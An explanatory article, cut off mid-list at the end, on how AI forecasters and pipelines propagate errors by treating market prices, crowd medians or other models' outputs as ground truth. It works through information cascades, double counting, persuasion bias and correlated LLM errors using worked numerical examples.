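# Cascading errors when AI systems treat other forecasters' outputs as ground truth

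## What it means to treat a forecast as ground truth

AI forecasting systems, trading programs and chains of software agents often work from numbers that other forecasters produced, such as a betting market's price, a crowd's combined opinion or another model's output. A cascading error occurs when one of those numbers is wrong and each system downstream accepts it and repeats it to the next. The mistake can then look better supported than it did at the start, because several sources now agree on it. People also copy one another's guesses, and much of the theory about this predates AI.

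### Forecasts, outcomes and scores

A forecast is a stated probability or value for something not yet known, and the outcome is what happens. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question, dated 12 December 2023, about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. The answer, yes, came on 14 March 2024. Until then, forecasters could not check their forecasts against the outcome and had to rely on evidence. Evidence can be public, or it can be a private signal, which one forecaster has and others cannot see directly, such as an engineer's knowledge that a test went badly.

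A crowd forecast combines forecasts from many people or programs into a single probability. The forecasting platform Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and reports that the result is often better than any individual user's forecast. Combining helps because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But a reader cannot tell from the published median how many users researched the question and how many looked at the earlier median.

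The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question with forecast *p* and outcome *o* (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is (*p* − *o*)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried the measure on ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are double what the modern formula gives.)

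The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the real chance of an event is *q*. A forecast of *p* then has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and the second is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. A forecaster who exaggerates in the hope of a better score is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". This holds only if *o* is the outcome. If another party's forecast *m* is used instead, the score becomes (*p* − *m*)², which is perfect whenever *p* equals *m*, however bad *m* may be.

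### Reading a price as a probability

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. When the contract costs 70 cents, people commonly read the price as a 70% chance. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justifies that reading. In his model, traders care only about expected profit and stake their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price settles where it equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At 70 cents, 70% of traders put the chance above 70% and 30% put it lower. If the first group puts the chance barely above 70% and the second puts it at zero, the average belief is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If the first group is certain of the event and the second puts the chance just below 70%, the average is about 0.7 +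 0.3 × 0.7 = 91%. A price of 70 cents is therefore consistent with any average belief between those two figures.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, responded with a model of more cautious traders. In its basic form, a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π, and sells if that number is negative. Purchases must balance sales, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is instead a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. Under other plausible attitudes to risk, and with moderately spread beliefs, the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) still describes the link between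 price and probability as depending on assumptions about traders that may fail in practice.

For everyday use, Wolfers and Zitzewitz's argument seems stronger, since few traders bet everything they have. But in both models, a price of 70 cents can occur whether traders nearly all agree or disagree sharply. The price in both models also measures what traders believe, so if they have all read the same false report, it can match their average belief perfectly and still be wrong about the world.

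### Evidence or ground truth

A market price can still be useful as one piece of evidence, because another forecaster's number often reflects more work than a newcomer could do alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that combining the system's forecasts with the market consensus gave more accurate results than the consensus alone.

A system treats a value as ground truth when it accepts the value as correct without testing it. This is appropriate for the actual outcome, barring recording errors, but not for another party's forecast. A system can still rely fully on a forecast without treating it as ground truth. For example, someone who knows that a price comes from a busy market with many well-informed traders may reasonably adopt it unchanged. The mistake is adopting a forecast without knowing what it is based on, because the system then has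 no way to react if that basis becomes unreliable. This mistake is hard to spot because, on most days, a system that knows the basis and one that doesn't will submit the same number and get the same score.

### An invented pipeline

Suppose a prediction market trades a contract on whether a regulator will approve a merger by 30 June. In January the contract trades at 40 cents. A news site then reports that the regulator's staff have recommended approval, but the reporter has misread a filing about a different company. Traders who believe the article buy the contract, and the price rises to 70 cents.

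| Step | What it takes in | What it produces | Evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecaster | The market price, 70% | A forecast of 72% | None |
| Averaging system | 70% and 72% | 71% | None |
| Analyst's report | The 71% average | "Markets and AI put approval at 71%" | None |
| Trading program | The report | Purchases that lift the price to 71 cents | None |

The AI forecaster's extra two points come from a general tendency to push favourites upwards, not from anything it found about the merger. Anyone who now looks for support for the 71% will find four apparent sources (the market, the AI forecaster, the averaging system and the report), all between 70% and 72%. Treating them as four separate pieces of evidence would be double counting, because they all rest on one misread filing. The trading program's purchases then make matters slightly worse by bringing the price into line with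 the report, as if traders had reached the same view on their own.

The AI forecaster could have stopped the error from spreading further by reading the filing. It would have returned something near 40%, and its disagreement with the market would have been useful to know. Correcting the article later is less effective. Traders who see the correction may sell and push the price back down within minutes, but the 72%, the 71% and the report stay in circulation. None of them includes provenance (a record of the sources, models and earlier forecasts behind a number), so people who use them later can't see that they depended on the article.

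Something like the reporting step already happens in the news. In *How Kalshi infects the news*, Rupar and Legum (2026) describe deals that CNN and CNBC struck in December 2025 with Kalshi, a prediction market. By July 2026 they had counted 58 CNBC articles that did little more than point to a Kalshi market on some news event. According to one headline, traders said Spencer Pratt would reach the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles, but he did not. That alone is weak evidence that the price was wrong, since favourites sometimes lose, but a reader of the headline doesn't learn why traders favoured him.

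### Three routes into a system

A forecast can reach an AI system as an input when the system answers, through the visible answers of its peers, or as a training target.

In the pipeline, the other forecaster's output enters as an input, and it can strongly influence the system's own forecast. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, shows many of its entrants a market price that is ten days old. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that the test's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. A model can also pick up forecasts that nobody deliberately gave it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that human forecasts appear in search results and in the text used to train large language models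 (LLMs), the AI models behind most such forecasters. For example, since May 2023 people had been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets in public. A model that matches the human crowd on such a question may have done so by finding the crowd's answer.

Forecasters can see their peers' answers when agents share a discussion, or when a forecasting platform shows users the current crowd forecast before they enter their own. In the extreme case, an information cascade, each newcomer copies earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. Milder copying can also mislead. In a variation on Manski's model, suppose every trader moves halfway from their own belief towards a price of 70%. A trader at 90% moves to 80%, and one at 40% moves to 55%. The spread of opinion halves, but everyone stays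 on the same side of the price, so the price does not change. A survey taken afterwards would find much closer agreement, though no trader had learned anything new about the event.

Developers train a model by adjusting it until its answers come closer to a chosen target, which may itself be a forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when high-volume market prices served "as the ground truth" than when final outcomes did. This is plausible because, on a single question, even a badly wrong price is usually closer to the real chance than the outcome is. In the merger example, suppose the real chance of approval is 40%. The outcome can only be 0 or 1, so its expected squared distance from 0.4 is 0.24, while the squared distance for the mistaken price of 0.7 is 0.09.

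Over many similar questions, outcomes become more useful than market prices because the luck in them averages out and their mean approaches the real chance of 40%. Lee and colleagues make this case with a small probability model in which noise in market predictions slows their approach to the real chance. An error shared by all the prices would be a worse problem, because averaging would not remove it. The researchers recommend using prices alongside outcomes, since a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to surpass them. For questions that have no outcome yet and no market, they suggest training on the model's own prediction from a later date, when it has newer information, but they note that this label may be too noisy to use if the model is not accurate enough.

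### Outcomes that come late or never

Once everyone has accepted a forecast, only the outcome can show that it was wrong, and that may take a long time. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses horizons from seven days to ten years for the questions it builds from public datasets. The merger question stays open from January to the end of June, and other systems can reuse the 71% forecast until then.

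Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the regulator blocks the merger, the AI forecaster's 72% scores 0.52 and an informed 40% scores 0.16. If the regulator approves it, which should happen four times in ten, the 72% scores 0.08 and the 40% scores 0.36, so the mistaken forecast looks better. It would take roughly forty unrelated questions with an error of this size for the average difference in score to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Outcomes can also be recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues mention repeated mistaken or disputed rulings on the betting platform Polymarket, and error rates of 1–5% when software decided the answers to generated questions.

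Because outcomes take time to arrive, evaluators sometimes score forecasts against another forecast instead. In ForecastBench's original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on open market questions against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before, then switched to the outcome once it was known. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the deadline approaches, which is generally true. But if this method were applied to the merger in January, when the price was at 70%, the AI forecaster's 72% would score 0.0004, close to perfect. A forecaster who had read the filing and answered 40% would score 0.09, 225 times worse, even though 40% better reflected the evidence.

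Some questions never get an outcome, such as what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted. One way to score forecasts on these questions is reciprocal scoring, which places respondents in groups and judges each person's forecast against those of another group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses an experiment in which 1,284 people completed ten forecasting tasks. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes, though the difference was not statistically significant. It may have done nearly as well partly because the forecasts used to judge respondents came from people with strong forecasting records, so respondents could assume those forecasts were close to the truth.

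*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) specifies when agreement can replace an outcome. In its design, forecasters answer one after another, the sequence stops at random, and most of them earn more the closer their answer is to the last forecaster's. Paying people to agree with a peer does not by itself make honesty their best strategy, but it does when the last forecaster has enough private signals that are independent of everyone else's, conditional on the outcome. A last forecaster who had only looked up the market price would not meet this condition.

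## How a sequence of forecasters stops learning

A sequence of forecasters can stop adding independent evidence even when each of them has some and reasons about it correctly. Two papers from 1992 explained how this happens when people choose one after another and can see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A is slightly more likely to be the better one (51% to 49%), and each person also has a private signal, equally reliable for all. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The next person infers that signal from the choice. It cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever signal she had, so the person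 behind her learns nothing about her signal from her choice. He is in the same position she was and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. All 100 end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

Nobody in this queue makes a mistake. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have known of two signals for B and one for A, and everyone from then on would have chosen B. But she had no reason to do so, because only other people would have benefited. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to later diners the herd externality. He also shows that people who do not yet know their places in the queue may all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

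### The model, one forecaster at a time

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model in which the chance of a wrong result can be calculated exactly. The people in the model decide whether to adopt a practice, but the arithmetic is the same for yes-or-no forecasts about the merger. Suppose that approval and refusal look equally likely at first, and that each forecaster has a private signal that is right with probability *p*. Given the true answer, the signals are independent of one another.

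Ann calls first and follows her own signal, since it is all she has. Bob sees her call and therefore knows her signal. If his own signal agrees, he repeats her call. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel, the chance of approval is back at 50%, and he flips a coin.

Carol sees both calls. Suppose they are both "yes". Ann must have had a yes signal, and Bob probably did too, though he may have had a no signal and flipped a coin. With *p* = 0.7, the two calls put the chance of approval at about 75%. If Carol's own signal is no, the chance falls to 57%, which is still above half, so it is rational for her to copy Ann and Bob whichever signal she has. Dan, who comes next, knows this and learns nothing from her call. He is therefore in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If Ann and Bob disagree, their signals cancel and Carol is in the position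 Ann was in.

To find how often the cascade is wrong, suppose the true answer is yes. Ann and Bob both call "no" if Ann has a no signal (probability 1 − *p*) and Bob either has one too or has a yes signal and loses the coin flip (probability 1 − *p* + *p*/2). Multiplying these gives (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. They disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and then the process begins again. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade, *W*, therefore satisfies

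*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)*W*,

which gives

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

For *p* = 0.7, the probability of ending in a wrong cascade is 0.39/1.58, or about 25%. After two forecasters, 59.5% of sequences are in a correct cascade, 19.5% are in a wrong one and 21% are undecided. After ten, 0.04% are undecided. On average, only two or three forecasters go before the copying starts, however long the sequence is.

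A forecaster who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time. Watching the others reduces that by only about five percentage points. Pooling the signals would help far more. A majority vote among 11 people who each reported their own signal would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote among 101 would be wrong about once in 77,000 votes.

The 25% figure depends on Bob's coin flip, which partly hides his signal. A revised version of a later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), assumes instead that people follow their own signal when the evidence is tied. The chance of a correct cascade is then *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), so at *p* = 0.7 a wrong cascade occurs about 15.5% of the time. This small change in behaviour makes wrong cascades much less common, but people still start copying as soon as one answer is two signals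 ahead.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way outside the model. The survey cites field experiments in which professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. These experiments don't show whether AI agents do the same, which researchers have begun to test in the laboratory with LLMs.

### Why a little evidence can break a cascade

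A cascade that a thousand forecasters have joined contains no more evidence than it did when Carol joined it. At *p* = 0.7, the public record still supports only a 75% chance of approval. Suppose a court filing then points towards refusal, and everyone knows it is about as reliable as one private signal. The chance drops to 57%. The next forecaster will put it at 36% if her own signal is no and at 75% if it is yes, so her signal matters again and her call reveals it. Any contrary report that is right more than 57% of the time would also break the cascade here. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved in 1992 that a public signal weaker than a single person's private one can break a cascade, "even if millions subsequently imitated".

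After a cascade breaks, forecasters start using their own signals again, but they may settle on the same wrong answer. Repeated public evidence is more dependable. In a calculation with *p* = 0.75, the chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person was 81% with no public reports. It rose to 86% with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

The 1992 paper also gives a real reversal as a possible example. In a New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. This is not very strong evidence of fragility, because people learned much more from eating the corn than they would have from a minor news report.

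A public report that would break a cascade late in the line can start one if it comes first. Suppose each private signal is right 70% of the time, and a report that is right 71% of the time appears before Ann makes her call. She follows the report whatever her signal, and so does everyone else. Long-run accuracy is then 71%, compared with 75% without the report. A slightly better-informed first forecaster has the same effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention in their survey that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, which kept the others from simply following the most respected judges.

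All of this assumes that forecasters recognise a cascade. Dan knows that Carol copied, so he gives her call no weight. Followers who don't realise that their predecessors also copied will grow more confident with every repetition, and a small piece of contrary evidence may no longer change their forecasts. The evidence also has to reach them, and the correction in the merger example might never do so.

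### What changes when forecasters report probabilities

AI forecasters usually give a probability, which reveals more than a yes or a no. Under the Brier score, which rewards honesty, every signal changes the report. With *p* = 0.7, each yes signal multiplies the odds of approval by 7/3 and each no signal divides them by the same amount. Ann reports 70% after a yes signal, and Bob reports 84% if he also has one. If Carol then has a no signal, she reports 70%, and Dan can infer her signal from the drop. Bikhchandani and colleagues use squared error as a simple case in which people eventually learn the truth.

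The reports must be exact, and later forecasters must understand them. Dan has to know that Bob's 84% already includes Ann's signal. If he does, Carol's latest number contains everything he needs from the people before him.

Cascades return when forecasters have to round their reports. If Ann can report only 0%, 50% or 100%, and *p* = 0.7, her best report is 50% whichever signal she has. Her expected squared error is then 0.25, against 0.30 if she reports the extreme her signal favours. Her report reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her also reports 50%. The survey uses this example to show that adding an option can make a group worse off, because the middle answer is safe enough for forecasters to settle on. The table extends the calculation to other scales, assuming that forecasters follow their own signals when there is a tie.

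| Answers allowed | Lead in signals at which copying starts | Chance of settling on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Two | 15.5% |
| 0%, 50% or 100% | None (everyone reports 50%) | Neither side chosen |
| Steps of 25 points | Four | 3.3% |
| Steps of 10 points | Five | 1.4% |
| Exact probability | Copying never starts | Falls towards zero |

Rounding to the nearest ten points does little harm when each forecaster has fairly strong evidence, but much more when the evidence is weak. If signals are right only 54% of the time, Ann's belief is either 54% or 46%. Both round to 50%, so every forecaster reports 50% and nobody learns anything from the others' reports. With signals that are right 51% of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that increasing the number of evenly spaced options from three to 49 brought no improvement. Coarse reporting can therefore lose the many small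 clues, spread across many forecasters, that a crowd forecast is supposed to collect.

A cap on reports has a similar effect. If nobody may report more than 75%, once the evidence is strong enough, a forecaster reports 75% after either a yes or a no signal. Thresholds and recommendations discard even more information. A program that buys whenever a forecast exceeds 60% makes the same purchase at 61% and at 95%. The headline that traders expected Spencer Pratt to reach the runoff reduced a price to a yes. A cascade can form when each system in a pipeline passes on only its decision, even if it computed an exact probability. The survey cites research in which patients refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

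### Signals of unlimited strength

So far, every signal has had the same modest strength. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied what happens when some forecasters may have much better evidence than others. With two possible answers and yes-or-no calls, the result depends on whether private signals have a maximum strength. If no signal could move an undecided forecaster beyond, say, 75% confidence, then nobody's evidence can overturn the public record once it passes 75%. If signals can be arbitrarily strong in both directions, someone will eventually have enough evidence to reject a wrong consensus, and the forecasters will settle on the correct answer.

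Forecasters who eventually reach the right answer may take a long time to do so. Suppose each sees a signal *s* between 0 and 1 that would lead an undecided person to put the chance of yes at *s*. For example, *s* could have density 2*s* when the answer is yes and 2 − 2*s* when it is no. If the answer is yes but the calls so far support no with 99% confidence, a forecaster will say yes only if *s* is above 0.99, which happens about 2% of the time. Each person who repeats the wrong call also makes the next one slightly harder to persuade. Signals of limited strength can produce a similar pattern, which Smith and Sørensen call a limit cascade. Each forecaster still has some chance of dissenting, but that chance shrinks so quickly that the sequence can stay wrong forever.

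Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that no data could distinguish a model in which decisive signals are extremely rare from one in which they never occur, and they treat the choice between the two as largely a matter of convenience. For an AI pipeline, it seems more useful to ask whether any system will look for the decisive evidence. In the merger example, anyone can find that evidence by reading the filing, but this takes time and computing power. Bikhchandani and colleagues also note that if obtaining private signals takes even a little effort or money, people eventually stop obtaining them, and learning stops however strong those signals could have been.

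The same problem arises when forecasters report exact probabilities. With *p* = 0.7, Ann's signal improves her expected Brier score by 0.04. Once yes signals outnumber no signals by three, the public forecast is 93%, and another signal of the same quality improves the next forecaster's expected score by only about 0.003. If that gain isn't worth the research to her, she will submit the 93% unchanged, which is an honest and exact report but adds no new evidence.

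Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can stop without everyone agreeing. If forecasters have different aims, the same probability can lead one to recommend buying and another to recommend selling. Observers who can't tell which aim led to each recommendation may end up seeing a steady mixture of the two that would look the same whichever answer was true. Smith and Sørensen call this confounded learning. Continuing disagreement among a group of systems therefore does not prove that new evidence is still coming in.

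### When the price adjusts

In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, adopting the practice costs the same however many people have already adopted it, whereas market prices change as people trade. Suppose Ann and Bob have both bought the merger contract, their trades have revealed two yes signals, and the price has risen to 84 cents. Carol has a no signal and puts the chance at 70%. She would have bought at a fixed price of 50 cents, but at 84 cents she sells, and her sale reveals her signal. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that these price adjustments prevent herding when traders have private information only about how an event affects an asset's value.

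Trading costs weaken this protection. When "yes" is five signals ahead, the contract trades at nearly 99 cents, and one "no" signal lowers its value to a trader by less than two cents. A two-cent fee would keep that signal out of the price.

Avery and Zemsky found that herding returns when traders are also uncertain whether anything has happened. Suppose, for example, that most people see only a 10% chance that the regulator has met to decide on the merger. If it has not met, the contract is worth 50 cents and people buy and sell at random. If it has, approval and refusal are equally likely, and every trader knows about the meeting and has a signal with *p* = 0.7. After two purchases, the price should be only about 54 cents, because the purchases were probably random. But a trader who knows about the meeting can tell that they came from two yes signals. Even if her own signal is no, she puts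 the chance of approval at 70%, so she buys, and her purchase doesn't reveal her signal.

This kind of herding need not distort the price, because the market can allow for how little information such trades carry. That is harder when the quality of traders' information is also uncertain, since a run of purchases may come from many well-informed people or from a few whom others are copying. Avery and Zemsky found that herding can then cause significant mispricing in the short run. Traders who mistook the trading program in the merger example for a well-informed buyer would have had reason to push the price even higher.

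## Counting the same evidence several times

Forecasters who don't know what evidence the others used may count the same evidence several times and become much too confident, even when everyone reports an exact probability.

Suppose a regulator is equally likely to approve or refuse a merger, so the odds of approval are 1 to 1. Then a memo leaks, and such a leak is four times as likely when the regulator plans to approve as when it plans to refuse. The memo raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three AI forecasters read the memo, and each reports 80%. A reader who takes the reports as independent multiplies the odds by four three times and gets 64 to 1, or 98.5%. All three reports rest on the same memo, which supports only 80%, so the reader expects to be wrong once in 65 such cases but will be wrong once in five.

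Double counting also makes the mistake harder to correct. New evidence worth 4 to 1 against approval should bring the forecast back to 50%, but the reader at 64 to 1 would only come down to 16 to 1, or 94%. After ten reports of the memo, the odds would exceed a million to one, and ordinary evidence would barely change the forecast.

### How many forecasters an average is worth

Averaging is safer than multiplying, since three reports of 80% average to 80%. But people may trust the average too much because many forecasters contributed to it.

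Suppose there are *n* forecasts, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of the sum has *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

An average of *m* fully independent forecasts would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

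*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten forecasters with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.

The same variance can be written as ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. Adding forecasters shrinks only the second part. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) adds a term for the square of any bias the forecasters share, which doesn't shrink either. The effective number leaves out this bias, so it measures how much an average gains from having many contributors, not how close the average is to the truth.

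The correlation between forecasters' errors depends heavily on how much evidence they share. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses a simple model in which each agent's error combines a part due to public evidence, with weight *w*, and a part due to private evidence, with weight 1 − *w*. If the two parts have equal variance, the correlation is *w*²/(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²). It is 0.5 when the weights are equal and 0.9 when public evidence has three-quarters of the weight. With a correlation of 0.9, ten agents are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

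### Extremizing, and when it overshoots

Averaging forecasts can also understate the evidence. Suppose two analysts have both read the memo, which is worth 4 to 1 in favour of approval, and each has interviewed a different lawyer, whose opinion is worth another 2 to 1. Each analyst reports 8 to 1, or 89%. Together they have evidence worth 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging their reports gives 89%, which is too low, and multiplying their odds gives 98.5%, which is too high.

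Forecasters often extremize an average, which means pushing it away from 50% (or from the probability everyone started with) to account for evidence that the contributors do not share. One way is to raise the odds to a power. A power of 1.5 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 8 to 1, and a power of 3 turns them into 64 to 1.

The best combined forecast depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which someone draws a coin from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see the coin land heads once, and each puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The best combined forecast is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips.

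To combine two forecasts, a reader needs to know what kind of evidence they rest on, as well as whether that evidence is separate. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If two experts each see a separate flip land heads, each reports a 2/3 chance of heads, but the best combined estimate is 3/4.

Extremizing has a good record, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes averaging the logarithms of the odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. Extremizing works when the forecasters know different things. But if the three AI forecasters all read the same memo, or the other two copied the first, any extremizing moves the forecast away from the correct 80%.

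The penalty for misjudging overlap depends on the scoring rule. Reporting 98.5% when the evidence supports 80% adds 0.034 to the expected Brier score, and so does reporting 80% when the evidence supports 98.5%. A logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes overconfidence more. The first error adds 0.35 to the expected score and the second adds 0.16. There is therefore some reason for a system to extremize less when it has no information about overlap, and some combination rules account for that uncertainty directly.

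### Followers who treat every report as new

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models a sequence of people who double count evidence. Everyone reports an exact probability, and private signals can be of any strength, so people who reasoned correctly would always end up at the truth. The people in the model make one mistake, which is to treat each earlier report as if it rested only on that reporter's own signal.

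Carol, who is third, adds Ann's report to Bob's without noticing that Bob's already includes Ann's signal, so she counts that signal twice. Dan counts it four times, once through Ann, once through Bob and twice through Carol. The count doubles with each further person, and from Bob onwards Ann's signal makes up half of the total.

In the table, Ann's and Bob's signals favour approval, and the signals of everyone after them favour refusal. Each signal favours its side by 7 to 3, but nobody knows how strong the others' signals are.

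| Forecaster | Own signal | Correct forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Bob | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | No | 70% | 84% |
| Dan | No | 50% | 97% |
| Eve | No | 30% | 99.9% |
| Frank | No | 16% | 99.9999% |

Four of the six signals favour refusal, yet Frank is practically certain of approval. If everyone before him had reasoned correctly, he could have ignored every earlier report except Eve's. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) explain more generally that earlier imitation makes a group's behaviour so redundant that rational followers should imitate it only a little.

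Eyster and Rabin proved that naive followers always have some chance of staying on the wrong side forever, and that their forecasts generally end at 0% or 100%. Sánchez Peña (2026), in an e-comment on the article, found and repaired a gap in the second proof without changing the result. Eyster and Rabin also ran simulations using the signals from the earlier example of unlimited strength, where very strong evidence is possible but rare. About 11% of naive sequences settled on the wrong answer with near certainty. By the tenth person, 11% of naive forecasters gave the true answer a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of those who reasoned correctly.

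Eyster and Rabin show that when two answers start out equally likely, people who reason correctly will be at least 99% confident in the wrong one no more than once in 99 cases. Wrong cascades among rational forecasters can be more common than this, but the forecasters in them are much less confident. If a system's 99% forecasts fail much more often than once in 99 cases, it is making some mistake, and double counting is an obvious one to check for.

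Naive followers may still be better off than people who forecast alone. With the simulated signals, a person who uses only their own signal has an expected Brier score of about 0.17, while the naive sequence ends at about 0.11. But if the penalty is the fourth power of the error, so that large mistakes matter more, the naive sequence does worse than someone who answers 50% every time. New evidence doesn't always help. Eyster and Rabin consider three forecasters who take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal each time. Any of them would learn the truth alone, but together they can become certain of the wrong answer.

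The model is deliberately extreme, and Eyster and Rabin don't expect it to match experimental data closely. There is evidence that people in such experiments sometimes give other people's choices too little weight. Eyster and Rabin argue that this error matters less in the long run, because a group stays wrong by giving early signals too much weight compared with later ones.

### Repetition in a network

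Forecasters often exchange views repeatedly, so the same evidence can return to someone who has already used it. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines persuasion bias as a failure to allow for this repetition. In its model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

Suppose one agent exchanges forecasts with four others that have no contact with each other. In every round, each agent replaces its forecast with the average of its own and those it receives. All five started with equally good evidence, so each starting forecast should count for 20% of the final one. After many rounds, the central agent's starting forecast counts for 38% and each of the other four counts for 15%. Averaging beyond the first round only does harm here, because the central agent already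 has the average of all five forecasts by then, and the others could adopt it and stop.

The market price in the merger example has a similar position, because every downstream system reads it directly or through another system. Being easy to find gives it influence that its accuracy may not justify. In an experiment on persuasion bias, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (*Influential listeners*, 2012) found that people gained influence by listening to many others as well as by being heard by many. A program that collects dozens of forecasts could therefore become influential even if it does no research.

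### Programs and models that fail together

Forecasters can also share errors without any contact. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Every version was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases even though they had not copied one another.

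LLMs have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a plausible wrong answer attracts people too. But more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers and architectures.

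These shared errors matter when one model's answers are used to grade another's. Kim and colleagues found that this inflated the scores of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, because mistakes the models shared were marked as correct.

Voting does not remove a mistake that most of the voters make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

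Three papers from 2026 convert such results into effective numbers:

- Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of one small model trade on which of two answers to a question was true.
- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related.
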